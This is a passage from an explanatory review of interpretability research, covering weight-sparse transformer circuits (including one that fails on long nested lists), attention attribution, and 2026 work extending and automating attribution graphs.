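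Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1. Over ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list of 50 tokens averages 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

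Probably the clearest advantage of knowing a model's steps is that they can be used to predict failures outside the sample. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A surrogate tree fitted to short lists could have had perfect fidelity without revealing this failure.

Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. To explain ordinary models, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every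 layer. Their results with bridges are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary language model. A weight is the same on every input, so its explanation isn't limited to one prompt, though the weight may have different roles in different circuits.

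### Attention and newer work

In ordinary models, the most obvious gap is attention. Researchers can split attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents, as Friedman and colleagues did for single heads, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 235 active latents at each position, a single head has about 55,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying each separately could be misleading. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and making attribution graphs, cites a follow-up on tracing attention through interactions between features.

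Other work from 2026 extends attribution graphs to new kinds of model, but each graph still describes only one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that take images as well as text. It also freezes attention in the same way, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to an image generator, where links that pass only through MLPs are the same for every prompt but links that pass through attention vary with the prompt.

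Some of the manual work is becoming automatic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label latents and group them into supernodes, which could let researchers search many graphs for interesting ones. So far, the method has been tried on one model and 15 reference graphs. It groups latents without using their layer, their position in the prompt or the links between them, all of which a person tracing a circuit would normally rely on.
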